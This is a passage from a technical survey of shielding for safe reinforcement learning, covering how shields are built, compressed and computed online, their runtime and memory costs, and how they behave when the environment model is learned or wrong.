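Removing irrelevant variables can save more computation than using a faster algorithm. The designer starts with the variables that the specification mentions, adds any that influence how those change, and repeats until there are none left to add. All other variables can be dropped without affecting the shield. Dropping 20 yes-or-no variables, such as whether each of 20 lamps is on, makes the model about a million times smaller.

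Sometimes keeping only the relevant variables still leaves too many states, and the designer has to merge states that differ in some relevant way. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives two conditions for merging states safely. The merged model must preserve the truth of every statement that the specification uses, and it must preserve which of the outcomes that matter to the automata are possible.

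If a merger breaks the second condition, a safety shield can still be correct when the designer gives the merged state every outcome that any of the original states had. The shield then guards against some events that cannot happen, so it may forbid harmless actions, but it will not allow a dangerous one.

Merging states can make a liveness guarantee false in an MDP. Suppose some doors are jammed shut, and the designer merges jammed doors with working ones. Every push in the merged model has some chance of success, so the MEC algorithm finds that a robot will charge with probability 1 if it keeps pushing, even though it never will at a jammed door. For a sound guarantee, the designer has to let an adversary decide whether the door is jammed, which turns the MDP into a game. The game takes longer to solve, and its winning region may be empty because the adversary can keep the door shut.

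A designer who wants liveness guarantees therefore has less freedom to simplify the model. Dropping variables that have no influence is still safe and should usually be the first step.

### One shield per requirement

A specification is often a list of separate requirements. If ten requirements each have a two-state automaton, the combined automaton can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and its product with the model can be 1,024 times the model's size. Ten separate shields each need a product twice the model's size, or about 20 times the model's size in total.

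For safety requirements, the combined shield allows an action only if every separate shield does. This is correct as long as some action is always left. Suppose one requirement forbids blocking the corridor and another forbids entering the lab during an experiment. A robot in the corridor outside the lab might satisfy both for the moment but have no move that both shields allow. The designer then has to treat such states as failures and compute the attractor to them, which requires at least part of the combined product. The saving is therefore largest when the requirements rarely interfere.

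For liveness, a designer can combine strategy templates instead, as in the previous section, at the risk of missing a solution.

### One shield per agent

Giving each agent its own shield can shrink the graph even more, because each shield needs to track only what its agent observes. In the line of cars, each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. By the earlier count, each shield then has about 51,000 states, however many cars there are.

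The obvious version of this idea fails because no local shield exists for a single car. The car can avoid hitting the one in front, but an adversary can always hit it from behind, and a damaged car comes to a halt that it cannot control.

Brorholt and colleagues solve this with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each agent's shield can rely on guarantees that other agents' shields enforce. The last car in the line has nothing behind it, so its shield can guarantee, without any assumptions, that it won't hit the car in front. The shield of the car in front can then assume it won't be hit from behind and guarantee the same for the next car, and so on up the line.

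The comparison used a maximum gap of 50 metres, reduced from 200, so that the computation of a single shield for three cars could finish. That computation took 78 minutes, while computing the local shields took 3 seconds. With the 200-metre gap, one local shield took 6.5 seconds to compute, and copies of it protected a line of ten cars. In a second test, on a chemical plant with ten production units and about 3.5 billion combined actions, computing all the local shields took less than a second in total.

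This saving can require promises that are stricter than the original specification. The plant's specification required only two of the ten storage tanks to avoid running dry, but those two depend on supplies from the others, so the local shields had to keep all ten from running dry. Brorholt and colleagues also had to write the promises by hand, and they describe finding good ones as an art.

Separate shields can also rule out useful teamwork. For example, two robots at a narrow doorway might be in danger only if both enter at once. If each shield has to be safe whatever the other robot does, neither robot may ever enter. Adalat and colleagues found that no set of independent shields could enforce the chosen rule in three of their six test environments. In one of them, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs to a goal, and the runner must always have a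 way back until it reaches the goal. Independent shields have to keep the runner away from the doors, because an agent holding a door might walk off.

Their remedy is a contract, which gives every agent an obligation that the others may rely on. If both holders must stay on their plates until the goal is reached, the runner's shield can let it through. Unlike the cars' promises, these obligations may depend on each other in a circle. A search tries many contracts and keeps those it can prove safe, and the learning algorithm then chooses the one that earns the most reward.

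However, contracts do not make the graph smaller. For each contract it checks, the algorithm has to build the product of the full joint state space with an automaton for every agent. In the largest environments, it considered up to 12,001 contracts and certified up to 390. The method makes separate shields less restrictive, but it would not help with a line of ten cars, where the joint state space is already far too large.

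Both methods cover only safety, and circular promises are much harder to justify for liveness. If a safety promise is broken, some agent must break one first, while all the others have kept theirs, so it is enough to show that no agent can be first. This argument doesn't work for liveness, because there is no moment at which a liveness promise is first broken. For example, two robots might each promise to clear a doorway eventually, provided the other does too. If both wait forever, the doorway stays blocked even though neither has broken its promise.

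Making the promises in a fixed order avoids this problem. If the first robot promises unconditionally to clear the doorway again and again, the second can rely on that when it makes its own promise. A designer could probably extend the approach used for the cars to liveness this way, as long as they can find an order in which every promise is achievable.

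## What does a shield cost while the policy is running?

Once a designer has solved the graph, a precomputed shield only has to look up an answer at each decision, which normally takes far less time than running the policy's neural network. The table of answers can use a lot of memory, though. Some shields avoid the table by analysing the next few steps during operation, but they must finish this analysis before the next decision.

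### One decision, step by step

Consider the three robots on a floor of 100 cells, with a ten-state automaton and 125 combined moves. Suppose the shield stores one bit for each combined move in each product state, which is 1 if the move is allowed. Each decision then has four steps:

1. Identify the state. The shield converts the latest sensor readings into a state of the model, such as robots in cells 12, 47 and 80.
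2. Advance the automaton. A small table gives the automaton's next state, say state 3.
3. Look up the allowed moves. The product states have a fixed order, so the shield can calculate the row number as ((12 × 100 + 47) × 100 + 80) × 10 + 3 = 1,247,803. It reads the 125 bits in that row.
4. Correct the policy's choice. A pre-shield sets the probability of every disallowed move to zero and rescales the rest. A post-shield checks one bit and looks for a substitute only if that bit is 0.

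In Pranger and Könighofer's library TempestPy, the designer writes a short function for step 1. It takes an observation and returns a value for each model variable, rounding continuous measurements if necessary.

Step 2 is needed because the shield may need to permit different choices for the same observation at different times. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield whose permitted choices depend on both an observation and a memory state. It calls the shield non-blocking if every permitted choice leads, with probability 1, to a situation that also has a permitted choice. A non-blocking shield never reaches a table row with no permitted choices.

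Shields that limit speed or acceleration also have to update their memory of recent positions. This is easy, since the shield just drops the oldest position and adds the newest.

Enforcing liveness adds little time. To do it, a STAR also updates its counters and adjusts the action probabilities before rescaling them. If the designer builds the template for a Büchi objective from distance layers, each state belongs to only one layer, so the shield updates at most one counter per step.

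Step 4 is harder if each robot has its own policy network, because whether one robot may enter a doorway can depend on what the others do. One solution is for the robots to choose their moves in order. The first robot picks from the moves that appear in at least one allowed combination, the second from those compatible with the first robot's choice, and so on. The result is always an allowed combination, but robots later in the order have fewer moves to choose from.

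### Compared with the policy network

A random read from main memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds. A decision requires a few such reads and a few hundred arithmetic operations, so efficient code should finish steps 2 to 4 in about a microsecond.

A fully connected network needs about one multiplication and one addition per weight. A network with a million weights therefore needs about two million operations, which take 0.1 milliseconds at 20 billion operations per second. A billion weights at two bytes each occupy 2 GB, and just reading them takes 2 milliseconds on a graphics processor that reads a terabyte per second. By these rough estimates, the shield's 1 microsecond adds 1% to the smaller network's decision time and 0.05% to the larger one's.

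If the policy is a very small network, the lookup could take as long as running it, but both would still be fast enough for almost any robot. Step 1 is more likely to cause a delay, because a robot whose only sensor is a camera may need a second neural network for it, and that network could be as slow as the policy.

### How much memory the table needs

The next table shows how memory grows with the number of robots. The first column of sizes is for the shield described above, and the other two are for shields that store less or more information.

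| Robots | One bit per state and combined move | One bit per state | Four-byte risk per state and combined move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 bytes | 125 bytes | 20 kB |
| 2 | 313 kB | 12.5 kB | 10 MB |
| 3 | 156 MB | 1.25 MB | 5 GB |
| 4 | 78 GB | 125 MB | 2.5 TB |
| 5 | 39 TB | 12.5 GB | 1.25 PB |

A table of allowed moves for three robots fits on a phone, but the table for five takes 39 TB. A safety shield can instead store one bit per state, recording whether the state is in the winning region, and use the movement rules to check whether each move stays in that region. This reduces the five-robot table to 12.5 GB.

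The saving adds some time to each decision. A pre-shield for five robots has to check 3,125 combined moves, which takes about 0.3 milliseconds if each check needs one memory read. A post-shield usually checks only the policy's chosen move. Either delay is acceptable for most robots, so memory does not rule out a shield for five robots. The year of computation needed to build it is a much bigger obstacle. Cano and colleagues also found that time ran out before memory did. They gave each shield in their benchmark 60 seconds of computation and set no memory limit, because no computation used too much memory in that time.

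Probabilistic shields can need more memory. TempestPy stores the risk of each move, so the designer can change the acceptable risk without solving the model again. At four bytes per value, this takes 32 times as much memory as storing one bit per move to mark whether it is allowed, which is enough once the designer has settled on a threshold. TempestPy also has to list every state of the model while computing the shield, which Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge restricts it to small state spaces.

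A Büchi shield for an MDP can be almost as compact as a safety shield. It stores one number per state, which gives the state's distance layer or marks it as losing. A move is safe if none of its outcomes is losing, and a safe move makes progress if it can lead to a lower layer. At two bytes per state, the table takes 20 MB for three robots and 200 GB for five. A parity shield must also mark co-live moves, and one state may belong to several live groups.

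### Compressing the table

Neighbouring states often allow the same actions, so a table usually repeats many entries. Decision diagrams and decision trees can both use this repetition to store the shield more compactly without changing which actions it allows.

A decision diagram for the three robots would take the bits of the state and the proposed move as input. Each robot's position needs 7 bits and its move 3, and the automaton state needs 4, for a total of 34 bits. A lookup follows one path through the diagram and tests each bit at most once. If every test needs a memory read, checking one move takes about 3 microseconds. A pre-shield that checks all 125 moves can save time by testing the 25 state bits first, since these tests give the same result for every move.

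If each node takes 16 bytes, a diagram with more than about ten million nodes needs more memory than the 156 MB table it replaces.

Decision trees compare numbers instead of testing single bits, for example by checking whether a ball's speed is below 4 metres per second. They suit models in which the designer has divided continuous measurements into a grid. In *Uppaal Coshy*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) built a shield on such a grid, with 1.43 million cells, for a bouncing ball that a player must keep in the air. A coarser grid makes the shield more restrictive and can even leave it with no safe action anywhere.

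Their compression algorithm starts with one cell and grows it into a larger box. Every cell in the box must allow the same actions, and the box must not overlap a finished box or cut another region into pieces that are no longer rectangular. When the box cannot grow further, the algorithm starts another. For the ball, it reduced the 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions in 53 seconds.

The tree has 481 times fewer entries than the table, but the saving in memory can be much smaller. The ball's shield has only two actions, so a table that stores one bit per action in each entry takes 358 kB. A tree with 2,972 leaves has 5,943 nodes, which take 95 kB at 16 bytes each, about a quarter of the table's size. That saving could still matter for a small embedded processor, and a balanced tree of this size needs only about 12 comparisons per lookup.

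Choosing better coordinates can shrink a shield more than compressing it does. When Brorholt and colleagues described the ball by its mechanical energy and speed instead of its height and speed, 1,300 cells were enough for a shield. The tool built it in 5 seconds and reduced it to 79 regions.

A tree can also help people understand a shield. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) replaced a table with 232,216 entries for a car on a three-lane road with an exact tree of 555 nodes. Its trees can test quantities that the designer supplies, such as the distance to the nearest car. One such test can replace many tests on separate positions, but the shield then has to calculate the distance.

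Even 555 nodes are too many to read quickly, so Rieder and colleagues split the explanation into levels. A 57-node tree shows how risky the current state is, and a second tree, with 45 nodes on average, shows which actions are allowed there. The method learns the second tree while the policy is running. On frozen-lake grids, where an agent on slippery ice must avoid holes, learning a tree took about 2 seconds.

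All these trees represent safety shields. A Büchi shield may compress less well, because the distance to the target changes even between states with the same set of safe actions. A tree that can test the distance directly would avoid much of this problem.

### Computing the shield during operation

Online shielding delays the analysis until the agent needs it. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) proposed doing this analysis in the time between decisions. For example, a robot in a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the next crossing, so the shield can analyse the exits from that crossing while the robot travels.

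Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each snake collects apples of its own colour and must avoid running into itself or its opponent. When the shielded snake enters a corridor, the shield does the following:

1. It uses a model of the opponent's behaviour to find every position the opponent could be in when the snake reaches the next crossing.
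2. From each of these positions, it explores everything both snakes could do in the next h steps. The number h is the horizon.
3. For each exit, it calculates the lowest achievable probability of a collision within the horizon, assuming that the snake makes the safest choices afterwards.
4. It allows an exit if δ times its risk is no higher than the risk of the safest exit, where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strict the shield is.

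If δ = 0.5 and the safest exit has a 2% risk, the shield allows exits with a risk of up to 4%. If one exit has no risk, any positive δ blocks every risky exit. The shield always allows the safest exit, so the snake never runs out of options. If the opponent makes a choice while the snake is still in the corridor, the shield can update the risks and reuse most of the earlier calculation.

Running time depends heavily on the horizon. Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 analyses for each setting, and all of them took less than a second for horizons of up to 17 steps. At 20 steps the average was still under a second, but the slowest took about 3 seconds. At horizons close to 30, the average was more than 10 seconds. The length of the snakes made little difference, although the number of possible positions grows exponentially with length. A full table would have to include them all, whereas the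 online shield explores only what could happen soon.

For comparison, they cite an earlier shield by Jansen and colleagues for a similar game, which took about six hours to compute in advance with a horizon of 10. The games differ, so the comparison is rough. The online method also repeats its analysis at every crossing. At half a second per analysis, it would use six hours of computing time after about 43,000 decisions.

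### What happens if the analysis is late

Könighofer and colleagues give no upper limit on analysis time, so the agent may reach a crossing before the analysis finishes. They therefore recommend the method only if the agent has a safe alternative, such as waiting. A delivery robot can usually stop in a corridor, but a car in fast traffic would need another fallback that a designer has already checked.

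They also recommend that the average time between decisions be longer than the average analysis time. This reduces delays but cannot eliminate them, since analysing an unusually complicated crossing can still take too long. The method is poorly suited to systems that decide at every step, because the analysis has almost no time to run and many more possibilities to explore.

Here the shield is likely to be much slower than the policy. The shield takes up to a second, while a network like the one used for Snake, with three convolutional layers followed by two linear ones, normally runs in milliseconds. The delay could be worse in simulated training, where a snake can cross a corridor almost instantly and training then has to pause until the shield is ready.

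### Why a finite horizon works for safety but not for liveness

A safety shield that accepts no risk makes the same decisions with a long enough finite horizon as with an infinite one. The attractor computation adds dangerous states in layers, and the number of layers is an upper bound on how many steps the environment needs to force a failure. A horizon of at least that many steps is therefore long enough.

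For the robot at the workbench, a horizon of two steps is enough, since taking the ramp can lead to a fall on the second step. With a horizon of one step, the shield would let the robot onto the ramp, where it is too late to intervene. A designer rarely knows the number of layers without solving the graph, but can sometimes estimate it. For a car approaching a wall, for example, the number depends mainly on the stopping distance.

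A finite horizon is also useful if the designer accepts some risk. Könighofer and colleagues point out in their survey that an event with a small probability at every step will eventually happen with probability 1. Over an infinite horizon, a limit on total risk would therefore rule out nearly as much as a ban on all risk. They suggest using the length of the mission or the expected battery life as the horizon instead.

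Any finite horizon is too short to enforce liveness, because a robot that spends every step of it at the workbench could still charge afterwards. If the shield required the robot to charge within the horizon, no policy could guarantee meeting that deadline, because the door is random.

A short look-ahead also does not show which way to go if the charger is beyond the horizon. The designer could compute distance layers in advance on a map without moving obstacles, and use an online shield only to avoid collisions. The layers would show which moves bring the robot closer to the charger, however far away it is. The guarantee would hold only if the collision shield repeatedly let the robot make progress, so the designer would need to assume that other robots do not block its route forever.

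### Keeping track of risk

A probabilistic shield that checks each action separately can let risks add up, as with the robot that repeatedly takes the ramp. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields that account for earlier choices.

The optimistic shield adds up the risk the policy has taken beyond that of the safest possible behaviour. If the limit is a 20% probability of failure and the safest behaviour has a 10% probability, the policy can add up to 10 percentage points. In the paper's worked example, the first choice adds 4.5 points, so the shield allows it. Recalculating the total from the whole history would take longer with each step, but a shield can keep a running total and add one new term.

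The optimistic shield does not fully guarantee the risk limit, because it counts only the risks on the path the agent actually took. Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged.

For example, suppose a coin flip sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with one harmless action and one that always causes failure, and the probability of failure must not exceed 50%. A policy can choose the dangerous action in one room and stay within the limit, but not in both. The shield observes only the room the agent enters, so it cannot check what the policy would have done in the other. To guarantee the limit, it must block the dangerous action in at least one room, which also changes a safe policy that chooses the dangerous action only in that room.

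Heck and colleagues also describe shields that start strict and add permissions based on logged behaviour, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. These shields can add permissions only between episodes. If the shield in the coin example could add them during an episode, it might permit the dangerous action in whichever room the agent entered, and failure would then be certain.

Queries take longer as the history and the number of logged choices grow. In episodes of 200 steps, the average query took under 4 milliseconds, including the simulator's overhead. This is thousands of times slower than a table lookup but fast enough for many robots.

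### Published measurements

The shields Alshiekh and colleagues built in 2017 covered small problems, such as the 602-state water tank. The more recent shields in the table below cover up to 1.43 million states or cells. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

| Environment | States or cells | Specification | Time to build | Time per decision | Effect of the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
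| Snake (Könighofer and colleagues, 2022) | explored as needed | Safety, 15 steps ahead | none in advance | under 1 second | Wins rose from 54 to 96 out of 100 |
| Bouncing ball (Brorholt and colleagues, 2025) | 1,430,000 | Safety | 218 seconds | – | Failures fell from every run to none in 10,000 |
| Voltage converter (Brorholt and colleagues, 2025) | 136,800 | Safety | 24 minutes | – | No failures in 10,000 runs |
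| Random walk (Brorholt and colleagues, 2025) | 40,000 | Safety | 82 seconds | – | No failures in 10,000 runs |
| Three-lane road (Rieder and colleagues, 2026) | 232,216 | Safety | 50 seconds | – | – |
| Frozen lake, 50 × 50 (Rieder and colleagues, 2026) | up to 2,500 | Safety, 7.5% risk threshold | 15 seconds | – | – |
| History-dependent shields (Heck and colleagues, 2026) | – | Safety with limited risk | – | under 4 milliseconds | – |
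| FactoryBot grids (Anand and colleagues, 2025) | 25 to 169 | Büchi | – | – | More visits to the required region, less reward |

Seven of the eight rows cover only safety. The exception, FactoryBot, has Büchi objectives, as does the LunarLander test from the same work. The table therefore has no measurements for Streett objectives with several pairs or parity objectives with many priorities. It also has no decision times for shields that use a precomputed table. This gap is minor because lookups are fast, but it would be useful to know how long identifying the state takes on a real robot.

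Build time depends on more than the size of the graph. The voltage converter has about a tenth as many cells as the bouncing ball, but its shield took more than six times as long to build. Brorholt and colleagues' tool finds possible transitions by running simulations, and it ran 20 from each sampled state of the converter but only one from each sampled state of the ball. Most of the extra time probably went into constructing the graph, and a faster game-solving algorithm would not shorten that step. Simulations can also miss rare transitions, so the absence of failures in 10,000 runs is statistical evidence of safety, not proof.

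Avoiding failure sometimes takes extra actions. The unshielded policy for the ball never hit it, because each hit was penalized. With the shield, the policy hit the ball about 35 times in each two-minute run. In other environments, a shield can increase the reward. The survey by Könighofer and colleagues describes a simulated delivery drone in wind. The drone learned faster and earned higher rewards with shields that had risk thresholds of 3% and 5% than with no shield or a shield that allowed no risk. The strictest shield made the drone fly all the way around a building.

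### Removing the shield after training

A shield's runtime overhead would matter less if the policy could learn the rules during training and then follow them without the shield. Könighofer and colleagues tested this with a Snake agent that earned rewards for cutting off its opponent. They trained it in several ways, then had each version play 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
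|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |

The agents trained with a shield did much worse once it was removed. The shield had kept them from colliding during training, so they had little chance to learn which moves were dangerous. Penalising blocked actions helped only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because the penalty applies to a move that could lead to a crash later, which makes it harder for the agent to learn what causes the crash. They conclude that the shield has to stay in place after training to guarantee safety.

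## What happens when the model of the environment is wrong or missing?

When a shield stays in place after training, its guarantee holds in the real environment only as far as the model is right. Engineers often train large policies in environments that have no exact finite model. A robot arm moves through continuous positions, a car's policy receives camera images, and many simulators let users sample an action's possible outcomes but do not list them.

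The safety guarantee then requires the model to include every outcome that can really happen and the shield to identify the current state correctly. Liveness also requires that the outcomes that bring the robot closer to its goal in the model actually be possible, as the jammed doors illustrate.

### One fall in a million pushes

Suppose pushing the door also makes the robot fall with probability one in a million. The MEC algorithm then deletes "push", because it can lead to x and nothing leads back. The door state d has no other action, so the algorithm also deletes d and "go to the door". Nothing now leads to the charger state c, so c cannot be part of a loop and the algorithm removes it too. The remaining MECs are {h, w} and {x}. Neither contains the charger, so the winning region is empty.

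The maximum probability of success also drops from 1 to 0 in every state. To charge infinitely often, the robot must push infinitely often, so it eventually falls with probability 1.

In practice this robot is quite reliable. It survives a million pushes on average, or nearly two years at one push a minute. It survives 10,000 pushes with probability 99% and 100,000 with probability 90%. A requirement that covers a fixed number of pushes would describe its reliability much better than one about infinite runs.

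A safety-only shield changes just as abruptly. It now has to forbid "go to the door", so the robot never falls but its battery runs out.

The opposite mistake, where the model omits a real risk of falling at the door, is worse because the shield certifies success with probability 1 when the true probability is 0. A liveness shield would also make the robot keep pushing, whereas an unshielded policy that stays at the workbench would never fall.

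The winning region depends only on which outcomes are possible, so a model error matters only if it changes which outcomes are possible. Such errors can be numerically tiny. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves this with an MDP and a safety specification. However small δ is, changing the MDP's probabilities by at most δ can produce a model whose optimal policies all satisfy the specification with probability 0 in the original MDP.

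Discounted rewards do not have this problem, because they give later steps less weight, whereas an omega-regular specification gives the millionth step the same weight as the first. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward effectively covers about the next 100 steps, so a one-in-a-million risk per step changes it by about one part in 10,000.

### What samples cannot show

If no model is available, the obvious alternative is to learn one from samples. The standard guarantee for such learning, called probably approximately correct (PAC), is that with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a policy whose chance of success is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on δ, ε and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

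Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a linear temporal logic formula has such an algorithm only if a fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies it. "Stay upright for two steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never fall" do not.

Their argument uses two environments that differ in only one respect. Imagine a robot in a room with two levers. A pull usually does nothing, but with probability p, one lever sends the robot to its goal and the other sends it into a trap. In the first environment the left lever is the good one, and in the second it is the right. Until a pull has some effect, the two environments produce identical samples, so the robot can only guess. The probability that at least one of N pulls has an effect is

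$$1-(1-p)^N$$

For a million pulls and p = 10⁻⁹, this is about 0.1%. For any N the algorithm fixes in advance, a small enough p makes the samples almost certainly useless. A wrong guess is also as bad as possible, since always pulling the good lever succeeds with probability 1 and always pulling the bad one with probability 0.

A simulator that lets the algorithm sample any action in any state does not help, because the theorem covers such algorithms too. A shield built only from samples has the same problem. To keep the robot out of the trap, it would have to forbid one of the levers, and the samples contain no information about which one.

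The robot at the door is a similar case. An engineer who tests 100,000 pushes has a 90% chance of seeing no falls, and would need about three million pushes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The theorem shows that no single number of samples is enough for every environment, but learning may still be possible in practice. Yang and colleagues suggest that a designer can get around the theorem by limiting the objective to a finite horizon, giving the temporal operators a discounted meaning, accepting a confidence interval that may turn out to be useless, or assuming something about the environment.

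### Assuming a minimum probability

The most common assumption is that every possible transition has at least some known probability p_min. A designer can then rule out a transition that has not occurred in enough samples. A transition with probability p_min fails to occur in N samples with probability (1 − p_min)ᴺ, so ruling it out with an error probability of τ takes about

$$N \approx \frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{p_{\min}}$$

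samples of that state and action.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a slightly different quantity, the ε-recurrence time T. Under a fixed policy, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. T is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state in such a set at least twice. The states that have recurred by then are very probably the ones that will recur forever, so a finite run is enough to judge infinite behaviour. Given T, the number of samples the algorithm needs is polynomial in T, the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/δ.

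The number of samples required can still be very large. The gridworld test by Perez and colleagues has a product of 12 states with four actions each, and T = 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula requires about 71 million samples of each state-action pair, or up to 3.4 billion in total. The run took about 40 minutes. The theorem then guarantees with 90% confidence that the policy's probability of success is within 0.3 of the best possible. Every policy they obtained was optimal, so a much smaller number of samples would probably be enough.

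If the designer knows p_min but not T, the same work gives an upper bound:

$$T \le 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon/2)}{\log\left(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\right)}$$

where |S| is the number of states. In the gridworld p_min is 0.2, which gives a bound of about 20 billion steps when the true value is 19. The required number of samples grows with T², so using this bound would multiply it by about 10¹⁸.

Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, first use p_min to learn the graph. They then compute the MECs of its product with the automaton, classify each as accepting or not, and learn a policy that reaches an accepting one. Their guarantee concerns regret, the total difference over K episodes between the best possible probability of success and the probability achieved. Regret grows in proportion to √K, so the average shortfall per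 episode shrinks tenfold when the number of episodes grows a hundredfold.

This guarantee does not hold while the robot is learning, since early episodes can violate the specification. The classification step tests each MEC as a whole, so it can miss a smaller winning component inside one that fails. The experiments cover only a gridworld where the agent must reach a goal and avoid obstacles.

Learning the graph can take far longer than solving it. The three robots on a floor of 100 cells have 125 million pairs of a joint position and a combined move. With p_min at one in a million and 95% overall confidence, each pair needs at least 22 million samples. At a million samples per second, that takes about 86 years, whereas computing the safety attractor took two minutes. If the designer knows that the robots are identical and do not affect each other's movements, the learner needs to sample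 only 500 pairs of a cell and a move, which takes 77 minutes. That knowledge saves far more time here than any improvement to the graph algorithm could.

### Safety shields from learned models

A learned shield can allow for errors in its probabilities by using a robust MDP, which gives each state-action pair a set of possible distributions. An adversary picks a distribution from the set at each step. If the true distribution is always in the set, a guarantee that holds against the adversary also holds in the real environment.

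*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds the sets from samples by computing a confidence interval for each transition probability. All the intervals contain the true values with a chosen confidence, and when they do, the shield keeps the probability of a safety violation below a chosen limit.

This shield also avoids the difficulty in Heck and colleagues' coin example, where a shield could not check what the policy would have done in the other room. With each action, the policy must commit in advance to how it divides its remaining risk budget among the possible next states. The expected budget after the step must not exceed the current one, even in the worst case. If the limit is 50%, the policy can assign a budget of 1 to one room and 0 to the other before the coin lands, but it cannot assign 1 to both.

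The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair in three environments, including a version of Pacman. The robust shields met the required safety probability whenever there were enough samples to build them. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety requirement at small and moderate sample sizes. Each result rests on only 15 test episodes for each of three random seeds, and even 45 safe episodes out of 45 would be compatible with a failure rate of about 6%.

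In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) keep improving the shield while the policy learns. They assume that the designer knows the MDP's graph but not its transition probabilities. The agent records every transition, and after every 1,000 episodes the program updates its probability estimates and computes a new shield. The shield allows an action if the probability of a violation within the next h steps is at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest action and any that are almost as safe.

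They tested this in five environments with 202 to 2,000 states. In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but riskier one, then follows it for 100 steps. In the gravity environment, it earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. The table gives the share of unsafe episodes under the final policy.

| Steps ahead (h) | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: unsafe | Gravity: reward |
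|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

Without a shield, 40.1% of crossroads episodes and 99.2% of gravity episodes were unsafe. At the crossroads, a shield with a 75-step horizon was therefore no better than no shield, while a 100-step horizon prevented all unsafe episodes. In gravity, the agent was safer with a longer horizon but lost almost all its reward.

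A cautious shield can also prevent the agent from collecting data that would show an action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explores at random, so the shield gives no firm guarantee during training. Their default estimator does not provide a formal confidence level either. In a simulation where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, the final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, partly because the shield often found no action that met its 5% limit.

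### Learned models and liveness

Solvers for robust MDPs can now handle every omega-regular objective. In *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that finds the states from which the agent can succeed with probability 1 whatever distributions the adversary picks. The algorithm only needs answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent has an action that enters a given set with positive probability under every allowed distribution. The number of questions is polynomial if the number of priorities is fixed and quasipolynomial otherwise. They tested the algorithm on models with up to thousands of states.

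*Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes the exact probability of success when linear inequalities describe the sets of possible transition distributions. The algorithm fixes a policy and works out the adversary's best response. It finds the end components in which the adversary can keep the run and make the highest priority odd, then solves a linear program for the probability of avoiding them. It then improves the policy and repeats until no improvement is possible.

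The alternative is to translate the robust MDP into a stochastic game, but the game can be exponentially larger. The direct method scaled much better on two benchmarks where the number of outcomes per action grows with model size. The translation was faster on a frozen-lake benchmark with few outcomes per action.

These methods still cannot produce a liveness guarantee from samples alone. Suppose an engineer observes a million pushes without a fall. The usual 95% confidence interval for the probability of a fall then runs from 0 to about 3.7 in a million. The adversary can choose the upper end every time, so a robot that keeps pushing eventually falls with probability 1, and its guaranteed probability of success is 0. More samples narrow the interval but leave its upper end positive, so the guaranteed probability stays at 0 unless the engineer can rule out a fall altogether, using p_min or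 knowledge of how the door works.

### Finite abstractions of continuous systems

A continuous system has infinitely many states, so a designer must group them into finitely many cells before using a graph algorithm. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that a safety shield computed on such an abstraction also works on the infinite system, provided the learned sets contain the abstraction's true transition probabilities. The shield may be stricter than necessary, though, because it cannot distinguish between states in the same cell. If a safe policy behaves differently in two such states, the shield cannot confirm that the policy is safe.

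The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If Anand and colleagues had divided all eight dimensions of LunarLander as finely as the two in their grid, they would have needed about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ cells.

Liveness is difficult even in one dimension. Suppose a robot moves towards its charger at 3 cm per step and the designer divides the corridor into 10 cm cells. From most positions, one step leaves the robot in the same cell. If an adversary chooses between "same cell" and "next cell", it can choose "same cell" forever, so the solver finds no way to reach the charger. If the choice is random instead, the solver finds that the robot arrives with probability 1. That is true here, but the solver would give the same answer if the robot's wheels always got stuck at some point in the corridor.

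The designer can fix this by adding the robot's speed to the model. At 3 cm per step, the robot leaves any 10 cm cell within four steps, so the model can count the steps in each cell and force a move to the next one after the fourth. This makes the model about four times larger, but the guarantee now holds against an adversary. Someone must still prove that the robot moves at that speed.

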